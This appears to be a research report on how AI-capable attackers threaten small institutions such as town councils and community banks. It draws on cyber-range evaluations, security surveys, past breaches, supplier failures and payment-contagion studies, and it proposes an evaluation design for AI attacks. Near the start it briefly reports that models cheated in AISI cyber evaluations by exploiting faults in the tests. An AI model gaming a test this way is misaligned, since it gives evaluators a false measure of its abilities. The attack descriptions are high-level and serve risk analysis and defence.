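Small institutions also use systems that no test range includes. A town's billing program may have many unpatched flaws, which would make an attack easier. It may also be so obscure that a model wasn't trained on its documentation, or so fragile that an intrusion crashes it and alerts staff, either of which would make an attack harder. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

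The ranges also leave out the risk of arrest, and they end before the intruder has made any money. At a community bank, an intruder who controlled every computer in the branch would still have to get a payment through the core processor and past the bank's checks.

Some features of the tests make the scores hard to interpret. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a fault in the test has shown some ability, but not necessarily the one the testers wanted to measure. The limit on tokens, on the other hand, can make scores understate what a model could do in a real attack. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a patient attacker could pay for more.

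Events outside the ranges suggest that weak targets take less skill to attack than the ranges do. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from four developers reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Models well below the December standard could probably already break into an institution with weaknesses of that kind.

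### A test built for small institutions

Government tests are moving towards better-defended networks. Tests on undefended networks no longer distinguish the best models from one another, so AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. These should show what large banks face. For a town council, the more practical question is which affordable defences would stop a capable model.

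A test of AI attacks on small institutions would need perhaps twenty different networks modelled on real town halls, water districts and community banks. Some would contain an unsupported billing program, a firewall several weeks behind on its patches, and a remote connection that an outside firm uses for maintenance. The banks would have a simulated core processor. The model would start outside the network or with one stolen staff password, because a test that begins with network access cannot measure the value of keeping intruders out.

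The defender would be one employee who reads alerts during office hours. In half the runs, an outside firm would also monitor the network, and the testers would record how long the intruder went unnoticed. A run would count as a success for the attacker only if it ended in a loss, such as a fraudulent transfer that cleared the bank's checks or files the town could not restore from backups.

The most useful part would be repeating every run with one inexpensive defence added at a time. If attackers succeeded on 15 of the 20 networks, but on only 5 once the billing system was on a separate network, a council could compare that difference with the price of separating it. Results for the models most criminals can get, which are the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the best downloadable models, would be more informative here than results for Astra with its safeguards off. Some runs should also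 give the defender an AI model. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large technology firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, but those firms, unlike the town, have engineers to act on what the model finds.

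## Surveys and measurements of staffing, patching and old software

AISI's tests show what a model can do to a network that nobody is monitoring. Most of the evidence on how many towns and small banks have such networks comes from surveys in which officials and managers describe their own organisations. These surveys cover shortages of money in much more detail than daily practice, such as how quickly staff install patches.

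### Budgets and staff in state and local government

According to the Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* (2025), 68% of American state, local, tribal and territorial bodies lack the budget for their main security priorities. The organisation runs the MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for these governments, and was campaigning to keep its federal funding when it published the figure. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents.

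The figure is still plausible, because a different organisation had already found much the same thing. In a survey by the Public Technology Institute, which trains local government IT staff, 64% of local IT executives called their security budget inadequate, according to Route Fifty's *Funding for local cybersecurity efforts is insufficient, survey says* (2023). The share was almost the same the year before. The shortage therefore predates both the federal cuts and the current AI models.

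Many local governments spend less than $100,000 a year on security, and some have no security budget, according to Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*. In much of the country, $100,000 probably wouldn't cover the pay and benefits of one experienced specialist. Most local governments also cannot borrow or find a large sum in an emergency, so a town whose firewall needs replacing partway through the year may have to wait for the next budget.

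Some local governments have nobody whose job is security. In Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026), Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security said that the person in charge of IT might also be the school nurse, or might be the town clerk's grandson, but he didn't say how common this is.

The states know more about their own position. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), by the association of state chief information officers and the consulting firm, surveyed the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Eight reported budget cuts, whereas none had in 2024. Asked for their five biggest barriers, 65% named legacy systems and 59% named a lack of money, up from 25% in 2022. The share naming a staff shortage fell from 49% in 2024 to 41%, but hiring hasn't necessarily become easier, since chiefs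 could name only five barriers and some may have dropped staffing to make room for money.

Some 63% of the chiefs had little or no confidence that local governments and public universities were protecting their information, up from 35% in 2022. Asked separately about local governments alone, 43% were "not very confident" in their security practices and nobody was "very confident". The chiefs often don't run the networks they were judging, and the fall in confidence could reflect stronger attackers as much as weaker security.

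### What small banks report

Surveys of small banks mostly measure how worried bankers are. In the *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), bankers ranked cybersecurity as their top internal risk for the ninth year in a row, followed by the cost and difficulty of introducing new technology. PCBB (2026), a bank that serves other banks, describes a January survey by the magazine Bank Director in which 92% of 257 executives named cybersecurity among their top concerns. Their banks had up to $100 billion in assets, so some were not small. Bankers were evidently worried before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and because the figure was already 92%, later surveys could show only a small increase even if attacks get worse.

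Pape (2026), in *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*, reports a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit the company that runs their IT systems. Many banks also couldn't say what software their provider runs. When a serious flaw in a product is announced, those banks can't tell whether it affects them. They can ask the provider, but if the answer is vague, a bank without audit rights can't insist on checking for itself.

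None of these surveys reports how many security staff a typical community bank has or how many days it takes to install a patch. Examiners look at both, but their findings on individual banks are confidential.

### Patching and outside help in Britain

For the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, compared with 56% of those with 50 to 249 employees and 73% of larger ones. Several other precautions had become more common since the previous year, but the survey did not list prompt updating among the improvements.

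The 34% could overstate or understate how many businesses patch within 14 days. A business may have a 14-day rule and miss the deadline, or have no rule but let its computers update automatically. Only 29% of businesses kept a list of their critical equipment, data and systems, and a business without one can easily patch the machines it remembers and overlook the rest.

The same survey shows how the smallest organisations differ from the others.

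| Share of UK businesses | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Reviewed security risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Has a continuity plan that covers cyberattacks | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |

Businesses in the middle of the table rely most on outside firms. Large businesses can employ their own specialists, while the smallest perhaps can't afford specialists or outside firms. Among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, 64% had an outside security provider, but only 22% had reviewed the risks from their suppliers. At least 42% therefore used a provider without reviewing the risks from any supplier, including that provider. In the smallest group, only 3% of the people responsible for security had an IT job. Most were owners,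 chief executives or other managers.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to the hypothetical town, because the survey includes no councils. The only public bodies it covers are schools, colleges and universities. A town hall with eight staff may well resemble a business of the same size, but it needs elected members to approve large purchases. The figures are probably too pessimistic for banks, since 89% of finance and insurance businesses said senior managers gave security a high priority, compared with 72% of all businesses.

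### Why old systems stay in use

Rules about installing updates don't help with systems that no longer receive any. The best counts of such systems come from auditors of national governments. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office examined the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of modernisation and found that eight used outdated programming languages, four depended on unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known vulnerabilities. Britain's National Audit Office reported the same year that central government had at least 228 legacy systems and didn't know how vulnerable they were to attack. One in three government security jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

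There seems to be no comparable count for towns or community banks. It would be surprising if towns did better than national agencies, which have auditors and larger budgets than any town.

Old systems survive mainly because they work. The hypothetical town's billing program produces correct bills every month. A council that replaces it pays a visible sum for a system that will, if all goes well, produce the same bills. Ipsos found similar cases in its interviews for the British survey. A large manufacturer said its machines rely on old software that could not meet the government's basic security standard, and a small health and care company said that in the current economy it couldn't simply find £18,000 for new computers.

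Replacing an old system can also go badly wrong. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from its former owner's computers to a new system. The data arrived intact, but the new system failed at once, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB took until December to return to normal. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. This happened to a bank with about five million customers and a large project team, so a community bank's manager might reasonably decide to keep an old system for another year.

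Replacing an old system becomes riskier with time because the people who understand it retire. Suppose a town clerk knows that the billing program charges 40 houses on a shared well in a special way, and nobody ever wrote this down. After the clerk leaves, the program still calculates the bills correctly, but the town can no longer tell a new supplier everything the replacement has to do. The added risk gives the town a reason to wait even longer.

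Often a supplier controls the system, so the owner couldn't change it even with money and staff. Buyers don't always use the power they have. One medium-sized British business bought a customer database even though it had noticed that the product didn't support two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. CSI, a technology supplier to banks, found that 69% of institutions were extremely or somewhat likely to stay with their current provider when the contract came up for renewal. CSI has an interest in that answer, and some of those banks are presumably satisfied, but a supplier that expects its clients to renew has less reason to hurry an expensive upgrade.

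### More flaws than one employee can patch

Public catalogues give each newly reported flaw an identifier (a CVE) and a severity score of up to 10. A flaw that scores 9 or more is critical, which generally means that it is easy to exploit without special access and could do severe damage. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven critical flaws a day in 2018–21 and 10 a day in 2022–25. The rate was almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

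No institution uses all the affected products, so its workload depends on how many of these flaws affect its own machines. Suppose that one critical flaw in a hundred affects something in the hypothetical town hall, and that each one takes the IT employee a day to read the notice, chase the supplier, install the patch and check that everything still works. Suppose also that the employee can spare one day a week for this, or about 50 days a year. Seven critical flaws a day worldwide would then take about 26 days of work a year, and 10 a day would take about 37, both of which the employee can manage. Twenty a day would take 73 days, and the town would fall another 23 patches behind every year. Doubling the number of flaws can therefore leave a town that used to keep up permanently behind, even if the employee works just as hard.

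The example exaggerates the work, which grows more slowly than the number of flaws because a single monthly Windows update can remove dozens of them. But it also leaves out all flaws that score below 9, some of which need patching too.

The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of how dangerous software has become. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that it also reflects the growth of the software industry and of the community of researchers who look for flaws. If there were twice as many programs, each as safe as before, researchers would report about twice as many flaws. Reports would also rise if more researchers searched the same programs, even though the flaws they found were already there.

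AI's contribution to the rise is also uncertain. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that the step up after 2021 may be connected with the first AI coding assistants, and the jump in 2026 with Mythos and similar models. But the yearly count stayed roughly level from 2022 to 2025, while those assistants were improving quickly. The 2026 figure covers only seven weeks, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview near the end of the first. On the other hand, Anthropic was withholding details of flaws that had no patch, so many of the model's discoveries could not have been in the catalogue by 18 May.

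British officials expect the patching workload to grow. On 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the cause is decades of "technical debt", meaning insecure or outdated code that nobody went back to repair, and AI can now find the weaknesses in it much faster. Computer Weekly quoted Whitehouse as expecting a "forced correction" across every kind of software, including commercial, open-source and online products.

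The agency addressed its advice to all organisations "irrespective of size", according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It advised them to deal first with systems that face the internet, and to install updates by default except where safety is at stake. SQ Magazine adds that the agency wants automatic updates switched on even for embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. Automatic updates suit a small institution because they take little of the IT employee's time, but they don't help with the billing program. The agency warned that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if its owners can't secure it, in which case the town would have to find money for a replacement after all.

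### WannaCry and Equifax

Two attacks in the spring of 2017 exploited flaws that the victims had not patched, though patches had been available for about two months. The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself between Windows computers and hit the English health service especially hard. The credit-reporting agency Equifax lost personal data on about 147 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites.

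| | WannaCry in the English health service | Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| Patch released | 14 March 2017 | 7 March 2017 |
| First official warning | 17 March | 8 March |
| Last day under a 14-day rule | 28 March | 21 March |
| Attack | 12 May | 13 May |
| Days from patch to attack | 59 | 67 |

The health service's central IT body sent warnings in March and April, but local organisations had to act on them. The National Audit Office later found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and infected another 603 health organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices. Every infected organisation had Windows machines that were unpatched or too old for support. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and did not make a fix generally available for it until the attack had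 begun.

Equifax had a stricter rule than most businesses in the British survey. Its security team told staff on 9 March to install the patch within 48 hours. According to the Government Accountability Office, the mailing list was out of date, so the message never reached the people responsible for the vulnerable system, and a scan the following week failed to find the flaw. An expired digital certificate had also stopped a monitoring device from reading encrypted traffic, which helped the thieves go unnoticed until 29 July. Equifax had plenty of money but lacked an accurate record of which machines ran what software and who looked after them.

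A 14-day rule, followed on every machine, would have prevented both attacks with more than six weeks to spare. But outsiders had found the vulnerable Equifax server by 10 March, three days after the patch came out, and the theft didn't begin until May. An attacker who started stealing data as soon as the server was found would have beaten the 14-day deadline. Now that a model can turn a public notice into a working exploit within hours, institutions can't count on a similar delay.

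### The institutions that surveys miss

The worst-staffed institutions are likely to be the hardest to survey, because in a small town the person who would answer is probably also the one who should be installing the patches. In a hypothetical group of 100 towns, 40 have an IT employee and 60 don't. Of the towns with an IT employee, 60% patch within two weeks, compared with 10% of those without, so the overall rate is 30%. If half of the towns with an IT employee answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the surveyed rate will be 48%.

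Statisticians can correct part of this error by giving more weight to the kinds of organisation that answered less often. The British survey weights its answers by size, industry and region. The correction works only if the small businesses that answered resemble those that didn't, and a business with nobody to look after its computers may well not answer.

The British survey is designed to exclude sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence, as well as public bodies. A separate UK government study, which follows organisations over several years, covers only medium and large businesses and high-income charities. In the American state study, state security chiefs answered on behalf of towns, which the study did not survey directly.

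People who do answer may not know the facts. Ipsos spoke to whoever had most responsibility for security in each business, yet 22% couldn't say whether the business had any insurance against cyberattacks. Attacks are even harder to report, because the victim has to notice them first. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attempted attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses probably attract more attacks, but they also have more people and equipment watching for intruders, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

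Internet scans avoid some of these problems because they can often show whether a town's firewall is out of date without anyone at the town hall answering questions. They can't reach the billing program behind the firewall, so somebody still has to visit the building to check it.

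## Earlier breaches of small banks and their suppliers, and how the damage spread

Surveys and scans can find weak defences, but only breaches show which ones lead to large losses. Six breaches between 2016 and 2025 are useful examples because nobody reported AI as a main tool in any of them. In two, thieves used a bank's own systems to steal from it. In the other four, attackers got into a supplier and harmed many institutions at once.

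### False payment orders at two banks

In February 2016 thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, they broke into the bank's network and reached the computers connected to SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment orders. They sent false orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of Bangladesh's dollars. The department accuses a hacking team working for North Korea. It charged one programmer in 2018 and two more men in 2021, but none of the three has stood trial.

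Bangladesh Bank was a large institution, but its security resembled that of a much poorer one. A police investigator said it had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect its SWIFT computers, according to Reuters' *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank* (2016). Reuters' *Bangladesh Police Blame SWIFT for Mistakes That Allowed $81 Million Bank Heist* (2016) reported a police allegation that SWIFT technicians had left the bank more exposed while connecting a new payment system three months before the heist. SWIFT rejected the accusation. The false payment orders reached New York with valid credentials, so checking the credentials could not expose them.

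Bangladesh has borne most of the loss. The stolen money went to three casinos in the Philippines, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026). The Philippine government recovered $15 million from one casino owner and returned it, but the other $66.4 million is still missing. In November 2026 the Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their report to the court for the hundredth time. SWIFT acted faster, announcing a security programme in 2016 that requires its members to meet basic controls, such as separating their SWIFT computers from the rest of the network, and to report on them every year.

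Cosmos Bank, a cooperative bank in the Indian city of Pune, lost 944 million rupees (about $13.5 million) in August 2018. According to Deccan Herald's *Pune court convicts 11 accused in Cosmos Bank cyber fraud case*, thieves withdrew 780 million rupees from cash machines in 28 countries and 25 million from machines in India, then sent 139 million to a bank in Hong Kong through SWIFT. Cyber Security Hub's *Incident Of The Week* reported nearly 15,000 withdrawals in a little over two hours, an average of roughly $770 each. Few would have stood out alone, but a running total for all the bank's cards would probably have revealed the theft within minutes.

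The attackers had compromised the system that approved card payments. Eastern Mirror's *Hackers siphon INR 94 cr from Pune's Cosmos Bank via ATMs* reports that the core banking system, which held the customers' balances, was not affected. Apparently no check between the two systems stopped withdrawals that exceeded those balances. The bank shut down its card payments after learning of the suspicious withdrawals on Saturday, but the thieves could still send money through SWIFT on Monday. A small team working over a weekend can easily make the mistake of closing only the route that thieves have already used.

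The bank, which belongs to its members, bore the loss rather than the cardholders. Police recovered 57 million rupees, about 41% of the Hong Kong transfer but 6% of the total. In October 2018 India's central bank issued basic security rules for urban cooperative banks.

### Four failures at shared suppliers

Banks increasingly rely on outside companies for payment processing, data storage and risk management, according to the Boston Fed's *More banks rely on outside tech service providers* (2025). Four such companies suffered attacks between 2023 and 2025.

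| Supplier | Date of attack | What it did for its clients | Institutions affected | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing Operations (US) | November 2023 | Hosted and backed up credit unions' systems | About 60 | Services went down |
| C-Edge Technologies (India) | July 2024 | Ran small banks' core systems | About 300 | Loss of access to retail payments |
| C&M Software (Brazil) | June–July 2025 | Connected institutions to the central bank's payment systems | At least six | Theft of money |
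| Marquis (US) | August 2025 | Provided marketing and compliance software | At least 74 | Theft of personal data |

The count of 60 credit unions comes from their federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont linked the ransomware attack on Ongoing Operations to a flaw in remote-access equipment for which a patch had been available since October, but this was not an official finding. The company also sold disaster-recovery services, so some credit unions probably depended on the failed supplier to restore their own systems. The supervisor reassured members that federal insurance covered their deposits up to $250,000, but that insurance pays out when a credit union fails, not when an outage prevents members from withdrawing their wages. The company slowly restored service by rebuilding its systems and reconnecting its clients.

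Much of the disruption from the ransomware attack on C-Edge, a joint venture of the State Bank of India and Tata Consultancy Services, came from the effort to contain it. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's retail payment systems, disconnected C-Edge to stop the ransomware from spreading. Customers of about 300 small banks lost access to those systems until it restored the connection the next day. Press reports put the banks' share of national payments at only about 0.5%, so the decision protected a much larger system, but customers with no other bank could not pay by phone that day. The security company CloudSEK traced the intrusion to a misconfigured server at a firm that worked with C-Edge, which would mean the attackers got in through a supplier to the banks' supplier.

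The attack on C&M Software resembles the Bangladesh theft, except that the false orders came from a supplier. Police in São Paulo said a C&M employee had sold his login details to the thieves for about 15,000 reais, less than $3,000. The thieves took money from accounts that C&M's clients held at Brazil's central bank to settle payments with each other. Estimates of the total vary widely, but police put the loss at one client, BMP, at 541 million reais, or about $100 million. BMP said its customers had lost nothing, so it had to absorb whatever the police could not recover.

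Brazil's central bank first responded by cutting C&M's connection. In September 2025, after a similar theft at another supplier, it capped transfers at 15,000 reais for institutions that connect through such companies. The cap applies until the institutions and their suppliers meet stricter security rules. Under it, moving BMP's 541 million reais would take about 36,000 transfers. In the break-even model, such a cap raises k, the cost of collecting the stolen money. It also inconveniences honest customers who need to make large payments.

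Marquis held copies of its clients' customer data, and the thieves took names, addresses, Social Security numbers and account details belonging to at least 400,000 people. They got in through a firewall made by SonicWall, which Marquis later blamed for the breach. According to a notice that one client filed with a state attorney general, Marquis responded by patching its firewalls, changing passwords, deleting unused accounts and requiring two-factor login for remote access. None of these measures was new or unusual in 2025. The banks had to warn their customers about the breach of Marquis's network, and those customers now face a risk of identity theft, probably for years.

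The thefts in Bangladesh, Pune and São Paulo all depended on weak control over payment orders. The systems accepted orders because they came from the right machine or used the right login. A stronger control would require something that a thief inside the network does not have, such as approval from a second employee on a separate device, or a telephone call before an unusually large transfer. Such controls would not have helped the clients of Ongoing Operations, C-Edge and Marquis, who needed either a supplier that kept intruders out or a way to operate without that supplier.

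### Why small banks fail together

Sharing a supplier can still be the safer choice. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, point out that a supplier can invest more in security than its individual clients can. Suppose 300 small banks run their own systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious outage in any year. On average, six banks will have one each year. If they all move to a supplier with a 1% chance of an outage, the average falls to three, but all 300 banks will now stop at the same time, about once every 100 years.

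An outage that hits 300 banks at once does more harm than 300 separate outages. A customer whose bank is down can usually borrow from a relative or use an account elsewhere, but if every small bank in the district uses the same supplier, the relative's bank may be down too. The supplier also has to restore all 300 banks with one team of engineers.

Kotidis and Schreft explain that banks don't keep a second supplier in reserve because competing suppliers' systems do not work together, a second full set of services is expensive, and switching suppliers is too complicated to do during an outage. Each bank also has reason to leave the checking of a shared supplier to its other clients, just as it has reason to leave the search for flaws in shared software to other users.

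Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers*, use scenarios for large institutions to estimate that a catastrophic attack on a shared provider could cause losses up to about 60 times those of a routine incident, mostly from interrupted business. A community bank has less money to lose, but probably also has fewer ways to keep operating during an attack.

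### A simulation of banks that cannot pay

Trouble can also reach banks that have never dealt with the failed supplier. American banks send each other large payments through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. They pay out of their reserves, the balances they keep at the Federal Reserve, and rely on incoming payments to top these up during the day. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses records of Fedwire payments from 2018 to simulate what would happen if some banks could not pay.

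In the main scenario, an attack stops one bank from sending payments for a day, but the bank still receives them. Every other bank pays as usual, and the model recalculates each bank's reserves at the end of the day. A bank counts as "impaired" if its reserves are more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. For example, if a bank averages $100 million at the end of the day and the standard deviation is $10 million, it is impaired below $80 million.

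An attack on any of the five banks that send the most payments would impair about 6% of the other institutions on average. The impaired institutions tend to be large, and together they hold about 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The five banks send nearly half of all Fedwire payments by value, while the median bank sends less than $1 million a day.

Eisenbach and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. For each day, they looked for the smallest group of smaller institutions whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the top five.

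| Institutions that attackers could disable | Days on which they could impair a top-five bank | Median number needed on those days |
|---|---|---|
| US banks with under $10 billion in assets | 23 of 250 | 5 |
| US banks with $10–50 billion | 101 of 250 | 3 |
| US banks and branches of foreign banks, under $10 billion | 180 of 250 | 2 |
| US banks and branches of foreign banks, $10–50 billion | 250 of 250 | 1 |

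The result for small American banks is easy to exaggerate, because the search chose the most damaging group for each day with hindsight, which an attacker would not have. On some of the 23 days, the large bank was probably already close to its threshold, so a few missing payments were enough. On the other 227 days, even disabling every American bank with under $10 billion in assets would not have impaired any of the top five. The branches of foreign banks make such a difference because they send very large payments for their size.

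Impairment is also much milder than failure. Community Banking Connections, citing this study, told community bankers that an attack on a set of small banks could threaten the "solvency" of one of the five. But the reverse test measures only whether reserves fall unusually low for a day. A bank can run short of reserves and borrow more without being insolvent, which means owing more than it owns.

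The simulated damage was larger when the attack hit a shared supplier. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential client lists to simulate an attack on a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks. On average, banks with 60% of the industry's assets became impaired. That figure appears to include the supplier's own clients, which the model counts as impaired from the start, so it should not be compared directly with the 38%. The company also differs from a supplier that serves only community banks, which send far smaller payments.

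In the simulation, if one of the top five banks could not pay for five days, the combined shortfall in reserves would grow from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion on the fifth. The Federal Reserve would have to expand its 2018 balance sheet by over 20% to fill that gap. But this assumes that the attacked bank sends nothing for a week and that all the others keep paying. Banks might instead hold on to their money as soon as expected payments failed to arrive. In a one-day version with such hoarding, the number of impaired banks rose only slightly, but banks other than the attacked one withheld an average of three quarters of a day's US GDP in payments.

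### A real attack on a payment supplier

Kotidis and Schreft studied a real attack that lasted several days and forced a technology supplier to take its systems offline. This cut off more than 50 banks and credit unions from their usual way of sending Fedwire payments. The paper does not name the supplier or give the date, in order to protect the victims.

Payments rise and fall for many reasons, so Kotidis and Schreft compared each day with the same weekday a week earlier. They then compared the change at the supplier's clients with the change at banks that did not use it for these payments. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday or a change in interest rates.

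On the first day, the number of payments the clients sent fell by 81% and their value by 72%. The analysis attributed drops of 33% and 46% to the attack. By the last day, the attributed drops had shrunk to 11% by number and 18% by value.

The clients kept paying because they had other ways to reach Fedwire. An employee could enter payments on a web page or telephone the Federal Reserve, which usually accepts only three payments per call. Either way, the bank needed authorised staff and identity checks in place beforehand, and some banks evidently struggled. On a normal day, 93% of the clients would have sent at least one payment, but only 74% did on the first day of the attack. Clients sent their largest payments first where they could, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening.

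The attack had very little effect on the whole system. The clients normally accounted for 0.7% of Fedwire payments by value, and the attack held up 46% of that, or about 0.32% of the total. If no client had found another way to pay, the loss would have been the full 0.7%. The effect was much smaller than in the simulation, where one supplier impaired 60% of the industry, because the real supplier's clients sent much less money and kept making some payments.

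The attack still affected banks that had no connection with the supplier. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure as the share of its incoming payments that usually came from the supplier's clients, which averaged 15% among exposed banks. For every percentage point of exposure, incoming payments fell by about 0.7% on the first day, so a bank with average exposure received roughly 10% less than usual. The fall was nearly twice as steep at small exposed banks as at large ones.

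How those banks made up the shortfall depended on their size and reserves. The largest drew on their reserves. Somewhat smaller ones borrowed from other institutions, mainly the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to their member banks. Small banks that had not been borrowing in that market were more likely to use the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to sound banks that are short of cash. Exposure affected borrowing by those with low reserves about four times as much as borrowing by those with high reserves, but the effect was still small. Exposure of 15% raised a low-reserve bank's chance of borrowing on the first day by about 0.6 percentage points.

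Borrowing and longer hours probably prevented a third round of trouble. The exposed banks sent significantly fewer payments than usual during normal hours on the first day, but the drop is not statistically significant when evening payments are included. The Federal Reserve lends only against collateral, which a small bank must arrange to pledge before it can borrow. Central bank lending can relieve a shortage of money, but it cannot restore the supplier's systems. Clients still cut off on the last day were sending 46% less by value, as large a drop as on the first day.

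Kotidis and Schreft found in their 2023 draft that a client's size made no difference to how far its payments fell, but in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (2025), they report that large banks performed better. One would expect this, since a bank with more payments staff can switch to manual entry faster. The average client was among the largest tenth of American banks, so the study may understate the difficulty for a bank where two people handle all the payments.

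A cyberattack can keep harming a small bank after its payments resume. Community Banking Connections describes research from the universities of Leeds and Durham on small banks that suffered cyberattacks between 2005 and 2017. Customers moved deposits to larger banks, which they considered safer, and the attacked banks attracted riskier mortgage applicants and lowered their lending standards. Losing depositors may threaten a community bank for longer than the outage does, even when the fault lies with a supplier they have never heard of.

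## AI-assisted attacks on financial institutions in 2025 and 2026

By the autumn of 2026, reports of AI-assisted attacks on financial institutions were common, whereas nobody has reported that the thieves in the earlier Bangladesh Bank and Cosmos Bank cases used AI. Officials in South Korea and India said that attackers were using AI agents against banks and lenders, and the security company Straiker said that a criminal group had used them against more than 400 institutions in Latin America. The harm in South Korea and India is fairly well documented, but AI's role is much less certain.

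### South Korea

The first breach came to light on 30 September 2026. The next day Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest, reported that attackers had exposed the details of about 25,000 customers. The number of firms known to be affected rose from seven on 5 October (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*) to 16 on 14 October (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). According to the latest official figures, more than 470,000 pieces of personal data have leaked from 37 firms (The Korea Times, 2026, *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms*).

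| Date of count | Firms affected | Data exposed | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people | None reported |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records | None reported |
| 5 November | 37 | More than 470,000 records | About 1 billion won ($745,000) |

These totals may exaggerate how fast the attacks spread. Firms spent October searching their systems for signs of intrusion, so some breaches added to later totals may have happened earlier. The November total covers all data leaks that firms had reported since 30 September, and the announcement doesn't separate those that involved AI from the rest.

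The 16 firms in the October count were four commercial banks, four savings banks, two credit finance companies, the federation of community credit cooperatives, and five online investment, payment and cryptocurrency businesses. At first the attackers took only data. The first reported theft of money came on 29 October, when the cryptocurrency exchange Pravang said it had lost 100 million won ($75,000), according to *Fines won't fix problem* (Lee, 2026). By November thieves had also taken money from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses. The regulator, the Financial Services Commission, said these firms' customers had lost nothing.

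Officials gave conflicting accounts of what data was exposed. In October the authorities said it included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which serve as national identification numbers. In November the commission said the leaked data included neither names nor those numbers. The November statement cannot be true of every incident, because Shinhan had reported that names were leaked. Customers would be wiser to rely on the October account.

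The attackers mostly targeted systems that financial firms had set up for employees, outside contractors and loan agents, rather than the core systems that hold accounts and move money. Loan agents find borrowers for banks, so they may need to know what a customer earns and how much the bank would lend. The leaked data included annual incomes and loan limits, along with names and phone numbers. A scammer who knows these details can pose convincingly as a lender. Jun (2026), in *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*, reported that the authorities issued a consumer alert on 6 October and began a month-long effort against such fraud.

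Regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23.4%. Many had not installed the latest patches or properly monitored systems that manufacturers no longer support. Others had nobody monitoring their networks at night, or had weak login and permission checks on systems that outsiders could reach. These problems were relatively common among payment companies and online investment firms. The commission planned to check 580 firms by the end of November and to make chief executives and boards more accountable.

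The Korean cases matter to small banks that rely on a core processor. A competent processor protects the accounts, but a community bank may also have a web page where mortgage brokers submit applications, or a site where staff take training courses. The bank itself or a much smaller supplier has to secure those sites, and customer data can leak from them even if attackers never reach the core system.

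During the same weeks, demand deposits, which customers can withdraw without notice, fell at Korea's five largest banks by 3%, or about $15 billion. They dropped from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*. Fixed-term deposits fell by only about 0.3%.

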